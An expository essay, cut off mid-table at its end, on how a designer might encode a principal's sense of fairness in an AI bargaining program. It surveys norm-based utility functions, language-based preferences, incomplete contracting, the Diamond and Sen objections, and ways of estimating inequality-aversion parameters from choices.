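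| Program's ideal | Fair split, Ruth–Tom | Lowest offer it accepts for Tom | Lowest offer it accepts for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50–50 | 30 | 30 |
| Shares by output | 60–40 | 24 | 36 |
| Shares by effort | 80–20 | 12 | 48 |

Ruth offers Tom 20. If Tom believes in dividing by effort, this is what he thinks he deserves. A program that uses equal shares as its norm values the offer at 20 − 1.5 × 30 = −25, and one that divides by output values it at −10, so both reject it. With either program, Tom loses the 20 because of a norm he doesn't hold.

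The programs can also make the opposite mistake. If Tom offers Ruth 40, the programs that divide equally or by output accept. But if Ruth believes in dividing by effort, she thinks she deserves 80 and would have refused.

Adjusting the 1.5 does not solve this. Consider a principal who believes in dividing by effort and is sometimes in Tom's position and sometimes in Ruth's. An equal-shares program would accept 20 for her in Tom's position only if the number were 2/3 or lower, and would refuse 40 in Ruth's position only if it were above 4. The designer has to change the ideal instead, so the program also needs information about how long each person worked and who had the better machine.

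### A norm-based utility function

Instead of choosing one ideal, a designer could ask how appropriate people consider each action in the situation at hand. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), use this utility function for an action a:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a).

V(π(a)) is the value of the money action a earns. N(a) is how appropriate the action is, from −1 for very inappropriate to +1 for very appropriate, and γ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Someone with a γ of 0 always chooses the action that earns the most money. N applies to actions, so two actions with the same payoffs can have different ratings.

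Krupka and Weber tested the formula on two games that offer identical final payoffs. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and can give any of it away. In the "bully" game, both players start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. They measured N as follows:

1. They recruited 199 people at three American universities who would rate the actions but never play either game.
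2. Each rater read a description of one of the games and a list of everything the dictator could do, with the resulting payoffs.
3. She rated each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The scale had no neutral point, because raters trying to agree with each other might have settled on it for that reason alone.
4. The experimenters drew one action at random and paid her an extra $5 or $10 if her rating matched the most common one in her session. She therefore earned more by predicting the shared view than by giving her own opinion.
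5. Krupka and Weber converted the four answers into −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them.

| Dictator ends up with | Action in the standard game | Rating | Action in the bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Leave things as they are | 0.93 |

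Raters judged dictators more harshly for ending up ahead by taking money than by failing to give it. The difference was largest for the moderately selfish options. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would choose the equal split in the bully game, and that more of the remaining dictators would take everything.

They then had 106 other students play one of the two games for real money. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 17% chose the equal split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who kept more than half, 40% kept everything in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Both predictions were right, and neither could have come from a utility function that depends only on the final payoffs.

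The choices also gave an estimate of how people trade money against appropriateness, with a weight of 0.656 on each dollar and 1.858 (γ) on appropriateness. In the standard game, keeping all $10 is worth 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07 and the equal split 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90. In the bully game, taking everything is worth 4.89 and the equal split 5.01. The better choice changes from keeping everything to splitting equally, although the payoffs and both weights are the same. With these weights, a dictator would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

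Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for games that other researchers had run. In one by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber, dictators could keep the $10 by declining to play, in which case the other player never learned about the game. Raters gave declining −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping all $10 in the standard game. When dictators had this option, the average amount shared fell by about half. In List's experiment, the option to take $1 raised the rating for giving nothing from −0.75 to −0.26. At the weights that best fit List's data, the higher rating adds as much to the appeal of giving nothing as about 65 cents would.

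Participants in Lazear and colleagues' experiment would give up an estimated $5.68 to act appropriately, almost the same as in Krupka and Weber's experiment, but the estimate for List's was only $2.67. Weights estimated from the $10 games generally predicted more fairness than occurred in the $5 games. Stakes seem to matter, though Krupka and Weber found no statistically significant differences between the weights in the three experiments.

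Raters overwhelmingly rated the equal split very appropriate, but most dictators didn't choose it, which suggests that raters weren't just predicting what people do. The ratings also do not seem to depend on the rater's role in the game. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected them separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found them stable.

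### Following a norm if others do

Krupka and Weber's ratings describe what people think one should do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that such beliefs are not enough to make someone follow a norm. In her account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to.

Suppose traders in a market usually settle by splitting the difference between their last two offers. A buyer who knows this, and thinks the seller expects it of her, will split the difference even if she could push for more. If she learns that most traders have stopped doing so, she may feel free to push for more, even if everyone still says splitting is right. She may also feel free to do so with a foreign seller who doesn't know the custom and so doesn't expect her to follow it.

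The formula could reflect this by counting γN(a) only when both conditions hold. Research on information avoidance gives some support to the idea that such beliefs matter. Grossman and Hua cite several studies in which fewer people stayed ignorant when they learned what others did or considered acceptable, though the effect depended on what they had believed before. With these conditions, a program has to find out two more facts in each market, and a seller who wants it to drop a norm can gain by claiming that nobody follows that norm any more.

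### New ratings for every situation

A designer who uses the norm-based formula might need to measure its two weights only once, since they may be stable, at least while the stakes are similar. But she needs new appropriateness ratings for each situation, and the formula does not predict them. Krupka and Weber had to ask people for ratings to find out that adding an option to take $1 raises the rating for giving nothing from −0.75 to −0.26.

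A dictator game with $10 has eleven possible actions, but the desk buyer's program can propose any price between 100 and 200 with any delivery time up to ten days. A proposal's appropriateness may also depend on the seller's costs, earlier offers and what each side has said. Appropriateness ratings can differ between countries too. In another study by Krupka, Weber and Rachel Croson, foreign-born students gave different ratings when trying to match Americans than when trying to match people from their own country. People may also judge the same action differently when a program takes it.

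The designer needs to collect the ratings separately rather than infer them from the principal's choices in the same situation. If she can set N freely after seeing what the principal did, she can make the formula fit any behaviour, and it will predict nothing about the next case. Krupka and Weber's test is convincing because the raters and the dictators were different people.

### Preferences over descriptions

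In *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review experiments in which people's choices change with the way the instructions describe their options. They conclude that economists should model preferences over descriptions instead of assuming that utility depends only on payoffs. In such a model, "take $3" and "give $2" can have different utilities even if they leave both players with the same money.

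A utility function over descriptions of deals fits much of the evidence better than one over payoffs. It accounts directly for Krupka and Weber's two games, and it can also account for List's experiment if the description of an option includes the alternatives to it. But it gives the designer more work, because each deal can be described in many ways and she needs a utility for every description.

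Language-based preferences also give the other side something new to exploit. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Capraro and colleagues in which recipients in a dictator game could choose the instructions that the dictator would read. A significant proportion chose wording that was likely to earn them more. Similarly, instead of just asking a program with these preferences for 160, a seller could write that any lower price would be taking money from his family.

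People can be swayed by how a proposal is worded, so a program that is swayed in the same way may be an accurate copy of its principal, but she may not want it to be. If she would be annoyed to learn that she had paid 20 more because of a verb, the designer should have the program rewrite each proposal in neutral terms before evaluating it. However, the difference between giving and taking sometimes reflects who owned the money to begin with, and a program that rewrites everything as final payoffs would lose that information.

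### An objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, accept that nobody can write down everything in advance. They compare the objective a designer gives an AI system to a contract between a principal and a human agent. A complete contract would specify what the agent should do in every possible situation, but real contracts leave most situations out. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) presents a complete contract as the ideal form of alignment, but adds that trying to write one produces complex and strange documents.

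Real contracts often work despite being incomplete because the people who sign them share laws, customs and expectations that fill the gaps. A buyer can tell a human broker to get her a desk for under 200 without adding that he must not invent a rival offer or threaten the seller. He knows that both are wrong and that she would not want them done in her name. If she gives a program the same instruction, the only constraint it receives is the price limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers work out how people connect a contract to the norms around it, and build systems that can do the same.

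On this view, a designer should not expect to list the appropriateness ratings in advance. The program would have to work them out in each new situation, roughly as Krupka and Weber's raters did when they predicted what others would say. This is more realistic than a complete list, but it is still a research agenda rather than a method the designer can use. The comparison with contracts is also imperfect, because a court can settle a disagreement about what a contract left out after it arises, whereas a program has to decide before it accepts or refuses an offer.

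Shared norms may also fail to settle the question. Ruth and Tom might live in the same town, know all its customs and still disagree about whether to divide the 100 equally, by effort or by output. Even if a program had complete information about the town's norms, it would have to ask Tom which of these ideals he holds before refusing 20 on his behalf, because people in the town hold all three.

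## Whether fairness can be a utility function at all

Asking Tom which ideal he holds helps only if a designer can turn his sense of fairness into a number for the program to maximise. Every formula so far, including the one based on norms, depends on this being possible. Some economists and philosophers doubt that it is. Fair-minded people sometimes make choices that no utility function over results can match, and they may not think of fairness as a preference.

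### One dose and two patients

The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Peter Diamond. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considered two people with equal claims to a single good that they cannot share. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug, and Ada and Ben need it equally. The doctor would rather toss a coin than simply give the dose to either of them. If she maximises expected utility over who gets the dose, this is impossible:

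1. Let u(A) be her utility if Ada gets the dose and u(B) her utility if Ben does. A fair toss is worth ½u(A) + ½u(B).
2. If she prefers the toss to giving it to Ada, then ½u(A) + ½u(B) > u(A), so u(B) > u(A).
3. If she also prefers the toss to giving it to Ben, then u(A) > u(B), which contradicts line 2.

No choice of numbers avoids the contradiction, because an average cannot be larger than both of the numbers that go into it.

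Diamond was criticising John Harsanyi, who had argued in 1955 that a society should rank policies by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out his assumptions: each person maximises expected utility, whoever ranks policies for society does the same, and society prefers one policy to another whenever everyone in it does. With equal weights and equal needs, the sum is the same whether Ada gets the dose, Ben gets it or a coin toss decides.

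A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the toss achieves nothing. Once the coin has landed, one patient has the dose and the other does not, just as if the doctor had chosen. Harsanyi also asked what someone would want for a society if she were equally likely to be any of its members. If the doctor gives the dose to Ada, someone equally likely to be Ada or Ben has a one-half chance of getting it. A toss gives her the same chance, so she has no reason to prefer it.

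A toss may still be useful because it prevents favouritism or keeps the loser from feeling slighted, but a utility function can include these effects. Diamond's example is a problem for Harsanyi only if the doctor would toss the coin even without such benefits. The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that we should give up an intuition about equality if it conflicts with the axioms of expected utility.

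People often defend the axioms by arguing that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Suppose the coin comes up for Ada. The doctor still prefers a toss to giving Ada the dose, so she would pay a little to toss again, and would do the same after every toss. Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with a story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she refuses because he has already had his chance. Her answer is sensible, but it makes her present preference depend on a past toss. A program that considers only who ends up with the treat could not give the same answer.

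Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar defence for people who violate a different axiom because they cannot rank some pairs of options. Such a person can avoid a series of bad trades by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In both cases, people can use memory to avoid exploitation, so the risk of exploitation is a weaker argument for the axioms than it first appears.

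### Fair chances in bargaining

The same problem arises when the other side proposes tossing a coin for the whole 100. Suppose the program uses Fehr and Schmidt's function with an α of 1 and a β of 0.25. Winning is worth 100 − 25 = 75 and losing is worth 0 − 100 = −100, so the toss is worth −12.5 on average. The program refuses it, although it would accept an even split.

Whether people accept an unequal offer can depend on how it was chosen. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied games in which two players want to agree but prefer different agreements, and one proposes while the other accepts or rejects. Players accepted and rejected proposals in much the same pattern whether the fair option was an even division or an unbiased lottery. In another game, a random draw, not a proposer, selected the offer. Players accepted an unequal offer more readily if the draw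 was unbiased than if it was biased, and a proposer's intentions cannot explain the difference. None of the models of fairness and reciprocity available at the time could account for both results.

A designer could apply Fehr and Schmidt's function to expected payoffs instead. Each side's expected payoff from the toss is 50, so the program values the toss the same as an even split. But this program no longer maximises expected utility, and it may try to back out if it loses the toss. In 2013, Kota Saito proposed a compromise that gives some weight to equal chances and the rest to equal results. If the weights are equal, the toss is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × (−12.5) = 18.75. The program then accepts the toss but still ranks it below an even split.

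People also seem to care whether the other side has a say. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let players dividing $10 choose whether the other player could reject their offer. A player who cares only about the final payoffs has no reason to allow this, however generous she is, because she can choose her preferred division herself. Yet 33 of 54 online players and 26 of 52 students gave the other player a veto. In another version, the proposer could keep the $10, in which case the experimenter would never recruit a second player. Many proposers still chose to play an ultimatum game, so they were not just avoiding the embarrassment of denying someone a say.

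### The guest who leaves the largest slice

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a conflict that doesn't involve chance. A host offers a guest a small, a medium and a large slice of cake. The guest would like the large one but thinks it rude to take the largest, so she chooses the medium. If the host offers only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. Her first choice implies that u(medium) > u(small), and her second implies the opposite. Similarly, someone who takes an apple from a full bowl may leave the last one.

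The guest chooses differently because what counts as greedy depends on the other slices, not because she is confused or her taste for cake has changed. This is much as the fairness of an 8–2 offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made a deeper objection by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's situation affects her own welfare, and from commitment when she chooses something she expects to leave her worse off than another option would. If she tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her ill, she acts from sympathy, but if it doesn't make her feel any worse and she tries to stop it because it is wrong, she acts from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two really differ in her reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she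 expects.

Sen illustrates the distinction between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. "The small one," he says, and the second replies that the first boy got what he wanted. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he should be content. His complaint suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should. But the example is open to dispute. Peacock discusses an explanation in which the boy is following a norm, and the economist Geoffrey Brennan's doubts about whether this is commitment at all.

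Fehr and Schmidt's β fits sympathy well, because being ahead makes the player feel worse, but it fits commitment badly. A committed person may prefer keeping 60 to keeping 50 and still give half, and an economist who infers her preferences from her choice will conclude that she prefers 50. Sen wrote that a person who never needed to distinguish her interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and what she actually does "must be a bit of a fool", and he complained that economists expect one ranking to describe all four.

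Sen's remedy was a richer structure that includes rankings of preference rankings. A principal might refuse an offer of 20 out of 100 and yet wish she were someone who would accept it. A single utility function can represent her refusal or her wish, but not the conflict between them.

### Writing the circumstances into the result

Defenders of utility theory usually reply to both Diamond and Sen that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. "Ada gets the dose after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ada gets the dose because the doctor picked her". If the doctor gives the first a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, and does the same for Ben, the toss is worth 1 and either direct award is worth 0, which removes the contradiction. Likewise, for Sen's guest, taking a medium slice is different from taking the largest slice left.

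Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made the same point about the dictator game, arguing that getting $90 is not the same as choosing to take $90 and leave another player $10. *Social preferences and expected utility* (Ismail and Peeters, 2023) uses this distinction to define social utility. It compares how much Alice values a situation when playing against Bob with how much she values the same money when playing against chance, and attributes the difference to Bob.

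In their example, Bob expects 10 whatever Alice does. Alice expects 5 if she plays left, 15 if she plays right, and 10 if she tosses a coin to choose between them. When she is alone, she values left at 5 and right at 15. With Bob, she loses 1 unit of utility whenever their expected payoffs differ, so left is worth 4 and right is worth 14. If she maximises expected utility in the game, the toss must be worth (4 + 14) ÷ 2 = 9. The toss makes their expected payoffs equal, so she loses nothing, and it must also be worth 9 when she is alone. But if she also maximises expected utility when alone, the toss must be worth (5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 10.

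Alice can therefore like equal chances and still maximise expected utility in the game, but only if she dislikes randomising when alone by exactly enough to cancel her liking for it with Bob. Nobody has an obvious reason to feel that way. To make her taste for fair chances fit expected utility without this condition, the designer has to include both Bob's presence and the toss in the outcome.

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this reply, which they call consequentialising. James Dreier and others have argued that any plausible moral view can be restated as an instruction to bring about the best result, as long as the ranking of results may depend on who is acting. Suppose Carl should not break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. Carl's ranking must then treat his own broken promise as worse than their two. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that some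 views still do not fit. For example, no ranking can represent a view that allows for dilemmas in which every option is wrong, because the highest-ranked option would always be permissible.

Peacock connects commitment with rankings that depend on who is acting. Such rankings are hard to apply to a delegate. If "I took 90 and left him 10" is bad from the principal's position, the designer has to decide whether it is equally bad when the program takes the 90 on the principal's behalf.

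Fuller descriptions restore consistency, but they can make a utility function useless for prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but her purchases also fit a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. This second function can't be used to predict what she will buy tomorrow.

A designer must also specify much more if the value of a gift can depend on which other gifts are possible. A dictator with $10 can choose among 11 whole-dollar gifts, from $0 to $10, so a function over gifts alone needs 11 numbers. A function that also depends on the menu, the set of possible gifts, needs a number for each gift in each menu. There are 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 possible menus and 11 × 2¹⁰ = 11,264 combinations of a gift and a menu. Without further restrictions, the designer can't infer from what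 the principal does with one menu what she will do with the others.

A simple rule can restore some of the lost predictions. Suppose the small, medium and large slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the guest, but she subtracts a penalty of 1.5 from the largest slice available. With all three on the plate, the values are 1, 2 and 1.5, so she takes the medium. With only the small and medium, they are 1 and 0.5, so she takes the small. With only the small and large, they are 1 and 1.5, so the rule predicts that she will take the large. If she takes the small instead, the penalty must be more than 2, and if no penalty fits all her choices, the rule is wrong.

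This rule is informative because it allows only one new feature to matter. In 1991, John Broome proposed a general test for such features, which treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The fairness of a coin toss would probably pass this test, but the colour of the coin would not. However, anyone applying the test must already have a view about what fairness requires, so the utility function records that view but is not the source of it.

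Counting the toss as part of the outcome also creates a technical problem. Expected utility theory requires people to rank all mixtures of outcomes, including those in which one outcome is certain. "Ada is certain to get the dose by a fair toss" is not a possible prospect, because a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. So the designer cannot ask for some of the comparisons the theory uses to measure utility.

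### What the delegate should do with the motive

Even if a formula fits the principal's behaviour, her program should not necessarily follow it. Suppose she refuses an offer of 20 out of 100 as responder and gives away 30 as dictator.

If these choices express preferences, the program should make the same choices. It is her money, and she doesn't have to justify wanting a fair deal any more than she has to justify liking sushi. A program that accepts the 20 leaves her with a deal she would have refused, and calling the money a gain assumes that money is all she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the idea that AI systems should in general satisfy people's preferences, but still think it reasonable in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Buying a desk seems to be such a task.

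If her choices are only habits carried over from repeated dealings, there is a case for overriding them. A broker who knows that a client always refuses in anger and regrets it the next day might reasonably wait a day before passing on her answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, in which an AI system follows the preferences a person would have if she were better informed or had thought longer.

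But the origin of a motive does not show that it is a mistake. Parents may love their children because this helped their ancestors' children survive, but learning this gives them no reason to love their children less. The program could instead tell the principal that nobody will ever know what she accepted, and that refusing cannot bring a better offer and will lose her 20. If she still wants to refuse, she has not overlooked anything, and the program cannot claim that she would accept if she were better informed. If she says she would rather take the money but doubts she could bring herself to do it, the program helps her by taking it for her.

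If fairness is a duty, the principal's preferences alone do not determine whether the agent should be fair. Someone who owes a debt cannot cancel it by hiring an agent who dislikes paying. If delegation removed duties, people could escape any duty by delegating it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related argument that an AI assistant should follow the standards of its role, which include respect for people other than its user, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. The more demanding version of their view requires that those who lose by a standard have no reasonable ground to reject it.

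A duty such as honesty works differently from a weight in a utility function. Suppose a seller's program can gain 40 by lying about its costs. If the designer puts a penalty of 30 on lying, the program lies, and if she raises the penalty to 50, it still lies when it can gain 60. To treat honesty as a duty, she has to remove every deal that depends on a lie before the program compares scores.

Most people agree that a negotiator should not lie, but it is less clear that a buyer owes a seller an equal share of the gains, or that a dictator owes a stranger 30. A duty to the other party also gives the principal no reason to refuse an offer of 20, since her refusal leaves him with nothing. She might refuse because she thinks people should uphold a norm against insulting offers, but that duty would be to others he might treat the same way. A program might therefore have to limit what it demands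 on her behalf, whatever she prefers, but let her decide which offers to refuse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every result. That may be true of a rule against lying, but Ruth and Tom's town would still disagree about how to divide the 100.

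## Recovering a person's social preferences from choices

Once the principal and her designer have settled on a formula, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, the designer needs the principal's α and β. The principal probably can't state them, because few people know how much money they would give up to avoid a unit of inequality. Economists instead ask people to make choices for real money, then look for the values of α and β that would explain those choices.

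### From choices to numbers

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) measured α by having people play an ultimatum game over £20 and say in advance which whole-pound offers they would accept. Suppose a responder refuses £5 and accepts £6. At some offer between the two, she is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and the researchers took the midpoint, £5.50. The proposer would then keep £14.50, which is £9 more than she gets, so 5.5 − α × 9 = 0 and α is about 0.61.

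Refusals of low offers contain no information about β, because the responder is always behind. Fehr and Schmidt inferred β from proposers' offers, which also depend on how much the proposers fear a refusal. Blanco and colleagues therefore designed a new dictator game. Each dictator made 21 choices between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and giving both players the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. If she first prefers equal payoffs at £11 each, she is indifferent at about £10.50 each. Keeping the £20 is worth 20 − 20β to her, so 20 − 20β = 10.5 and β = 0.475.

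This method works only for people who switch once between the two answers. The researchers left out the 11 of 72 participants who did not. It also gives only a limit for people at the extremes. Someone who refuses everything below half could have any α of 4.5 or more.

### Allowing for inconsistent choices

People who face the same offer twice may accept it once and refuse it once. Most researchers therefore assume that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher utility. A common version is the logit or softmax rule:

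probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_accept − U_refuse)/τ)).

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half. The larger τ is, the more random the choices are.

Suppose a principal refuses 20 out of 100, accepts 40, and receives an offer of 30 twice, accepting it once and refusing it once. If τ is 10, three possible values of α give these choices the following probabilities:

| α | Refuse 20 | Accept 30 | Refuse 30 | Accept 40 | All four choices |
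|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

The last column is the product of the other four. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable, here 0.75. In practice, a computer searches over many values of α and τ together.

A Bayesian method keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. If the designer starts by thinking the three values equally likely, then after these four choices her probabilities should be 41% for 0.75, 33% for 1 and 26% for 0.5. This leaves a lot of doubt, even though she has assumed the formula is right and that she knows τ.

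If the formula also has a weight on the principal's own payoff, doubling every weight and τ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the ratios between these numbers are meaningful, so the designer has to fix one of them.

### Three explanations for one refusal

More choices of the same kind reduce the uncertainty about α, but they cannot show that α is the right thing to measure. Suppose the principal refuses an offer of 20 out of 100. With an α of 0.75, as before, accepting is worth −25 to her. The gap between the two payoffs is always twice the amount by which her offer x falls short of 50, so for offers up to half the formula is the same as

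U = x − 1.5 × (50 − x).

The penalty in this formula could have at least three sources:

- Inequality aversion: she dislikes having less than the other player, so the penalty always applies.
- Reciprocity: she resents a proposer who could have offered half and chose not to, so the penalty applies only if a person chose the offer.
- A norm of equal division: she thinks people should share a windfall equally, however the split came about, but that anyone who earned the money may keep it. The penalty applies only if nobody earned the money.

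In an ordinary ultimatum game, a proposer chooses how to divide money that nobody earned. All three explanations then give the same utility for every offer up to half, so no number of these games could separate them. They disagree when the circumstances change:

| Source of the offer of 20 | Inequality aversion | Reciprocity | Equal division of windfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer divides a windfall | −25, refuse | −25, refuse | −25, refuse |
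| Random device divides a windfall | −25, refuse | 20, accept | −25, refuse |
| Proposer divides money he earned | −25, refuse | −25, refuse | 20, accept |

If a designer fits an inequality-aversion model to a principal who cares about reciprocity, the program will reject an offer of 20 from a random device when she would have accepted it. It will also wrongly reject an unequal split of earned money if she believes only windfalls should be divided equally. A better estimate of α would increase the program's confidence in these choices without correcting them.

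The designer can't safely assume that one explanation fits everybody, since some of Blount's responders refused very unequal offers even from a random device. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews evidence that merit and luck also affect how people want to divide money.

She can learn more by asking the principal about the last two cases in the table, because each explanation predicts a different pair of answers. If the principal would accept both offers, none of the three explanations is right as it stands. The principal might be a reciprocator who doesn't think it unkind of someone to keep what he earned. One answer isn't conclusive, because choices are noisy. With a τ of 10, refusing the random device's offer is about eight times as likely under inequality aversion as under reciprocity, so a refusal would strongly favor inequality aversion over reciprocity.

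### Groups and individuals

Blanco and colleagues tested how far α and β carry over to other situations. The same 61 people also made ultimatum offers, played a public goods game in pairs, and played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. They played each game once and learned the results only at the end, when the experimenters paid them for one game drawn at random.

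The researchers used Fehr and Schmidt's formula to work out who should make each choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a second player whose partner has cooperated can cooperate too, and both get £14. If she defects, she gets £17 and her partner gets £7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to her, and cooperating is worth 14, so she should defect if her β is below 0.3.

| Choice | Who should make it | People in that group | People who made the choice | From that group | From the rest |
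|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first player cooperated | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

In the first three rows, the number of people who made the choice is not significantly different from the number the formula predicts, but often different people made it than the formula predicts. Seventeen people contributed nothing to the public good, close to the expected 20, yet ten of them had a β that would have allowed them to contribute. In the last row, almost twice as many people defected as the formula predicts, but β did help to identify them.

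Some of these predictions also depend on beliefs. The prediction for first players assumes they know how likely the second player is to cooperate, and someone with a low β may still offer half if she expects lower offers to be rejected. A person whose α and β are estimated correctly can therefore still depart from a prediction if she expects others to behave differently than it assumes.

Noise may also partly explain this, since a single choice per game is a rough measure of anybody's preferences. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people who cooperated as second players also tended to make higher ultimatum offers and contribute more to the public good. Nine people were cooperative in all of these choices and as first players, and eleven were cooperative in none of them.

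Blanco and colleagues conclude that different motives drive people in different games and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. The formula can describe a group because α and β stand in for whichever motive matters in each game. The researchers suggest that one person might need two values of β, one for dividing money with a passive recipient and another for returning a favour. A designer should therefore measure the principal's preferences in situations like those the program will face, which makes a dictator game a poor test for a program that answers offers.

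The designer might do better to sort people into a few types than to estimate each person's preferences separately. In *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) estimated a model that includes both reciprocity and concern for payoffs, and let the data determine the types. They found three, all stable over time and none purely selfish. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they reported that knowing a person's type substantially improved predictions of what she would do in other games, but that using her own estimated parameters added little or nothing.

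This makes the designer's job easier, because assigning a principal to one of three types should take fewer choices than estimating several parameters precisely. But it fits less well with the idea of a delegate that copies one person, because two principals of the same type would get the same program even if one would refuse an offer of 25 and the other would accept it.

A designer who knows nothing about the principal can start from an average. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the average β was 0.331. A responder with the average α would refuse offers below about 24 out of 100, and the ends of the range imply thresholds of about 19 and 28. A dictator with the average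 β would keep everything.

That range describes uncertainty about the average, and individuals differ much more. In a smaller version of the analysis, with 85 estimates, Nunnari and Pozzi found large differences between studies and between people. The estimates also depended on the task and who took part. An average from one kind of experiment may therefore be the wrong starting point for a different kind of negotiation.

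### Choosing parameters after the fact

In 2010, the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen parameters and extra assumptions to fit results they already knew, so the formula's agreement with those results was weak evidence for it. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a reply that year. Their original paper had at least applied the same distribution of α and β to several games.

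Blanco and colleagues' experiment gives some support to each side. It used new participants, so Fehr and Schmidt could not have adjusted their numbers to fit them:

| α | Fehr and Schmidt's proportions | New participants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 30% | 31% |
| 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% |

The new participants' values of α were distributed much as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but their values of β were not. About 56% had a β of at least 0.5, compared with the assumed 40%.

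The extra assumptions did worse. Blanco and colleagues found almost no relation between α and β (a correlation of −0.03), although Fehr and Schmidt's account of punishment relies on a close one. They also found that 23 of the 61 participants had a β larger than their α, which the formula rules out. Earlier experiments could not have revealed either result, because no one had measured both numbers in the same people.

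Blanco and colleagues also fitted a single α and β to everybody's choices and got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 implied by Fehr and Schmidt's proportions. A designer who looked only at these group estimates would think the formula worked. To find out whether it works for her principal, she needs to fit it to some of the principal's choices and check whether it predicts the rest. The choices it has to predict should include some from a different situation, such as an offer made by a random device.

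### Programs that learn from play

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues built an early program that learned social preferences and used them to bargain (*Learning Social Preferences in Games*, 2004). Two players needed tiles of the right colours to move their pieces across a board of coloured squares to a goal. One player proposed an exchange of tiles, and the other accepted or refused. If she refused, both kept the tiles they had, so this was an ultimatum game in which the players had different fallbacks.

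The researchers assumed that a responder weighs four things: her own gain from the trade, the total gain, how far her final score exceeds the proposer's, and how far her gain exceeds his. They used the logit rule to turn the weighted sum into a probability of acceptance. They let responders belong to different types, each with its own weights, and estimated the weights and each type's share together. After 192 games among 32 people, two types were enough, with about 36% of responders in one and 63% in the other. When the researchers allowed a third type, its estimated share was tiny.

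They then tested the program as proposer against ten new people, in 21 games. Other proposers played the same games with the same tiles:

| Proposer | Total reward | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with learned preferences | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
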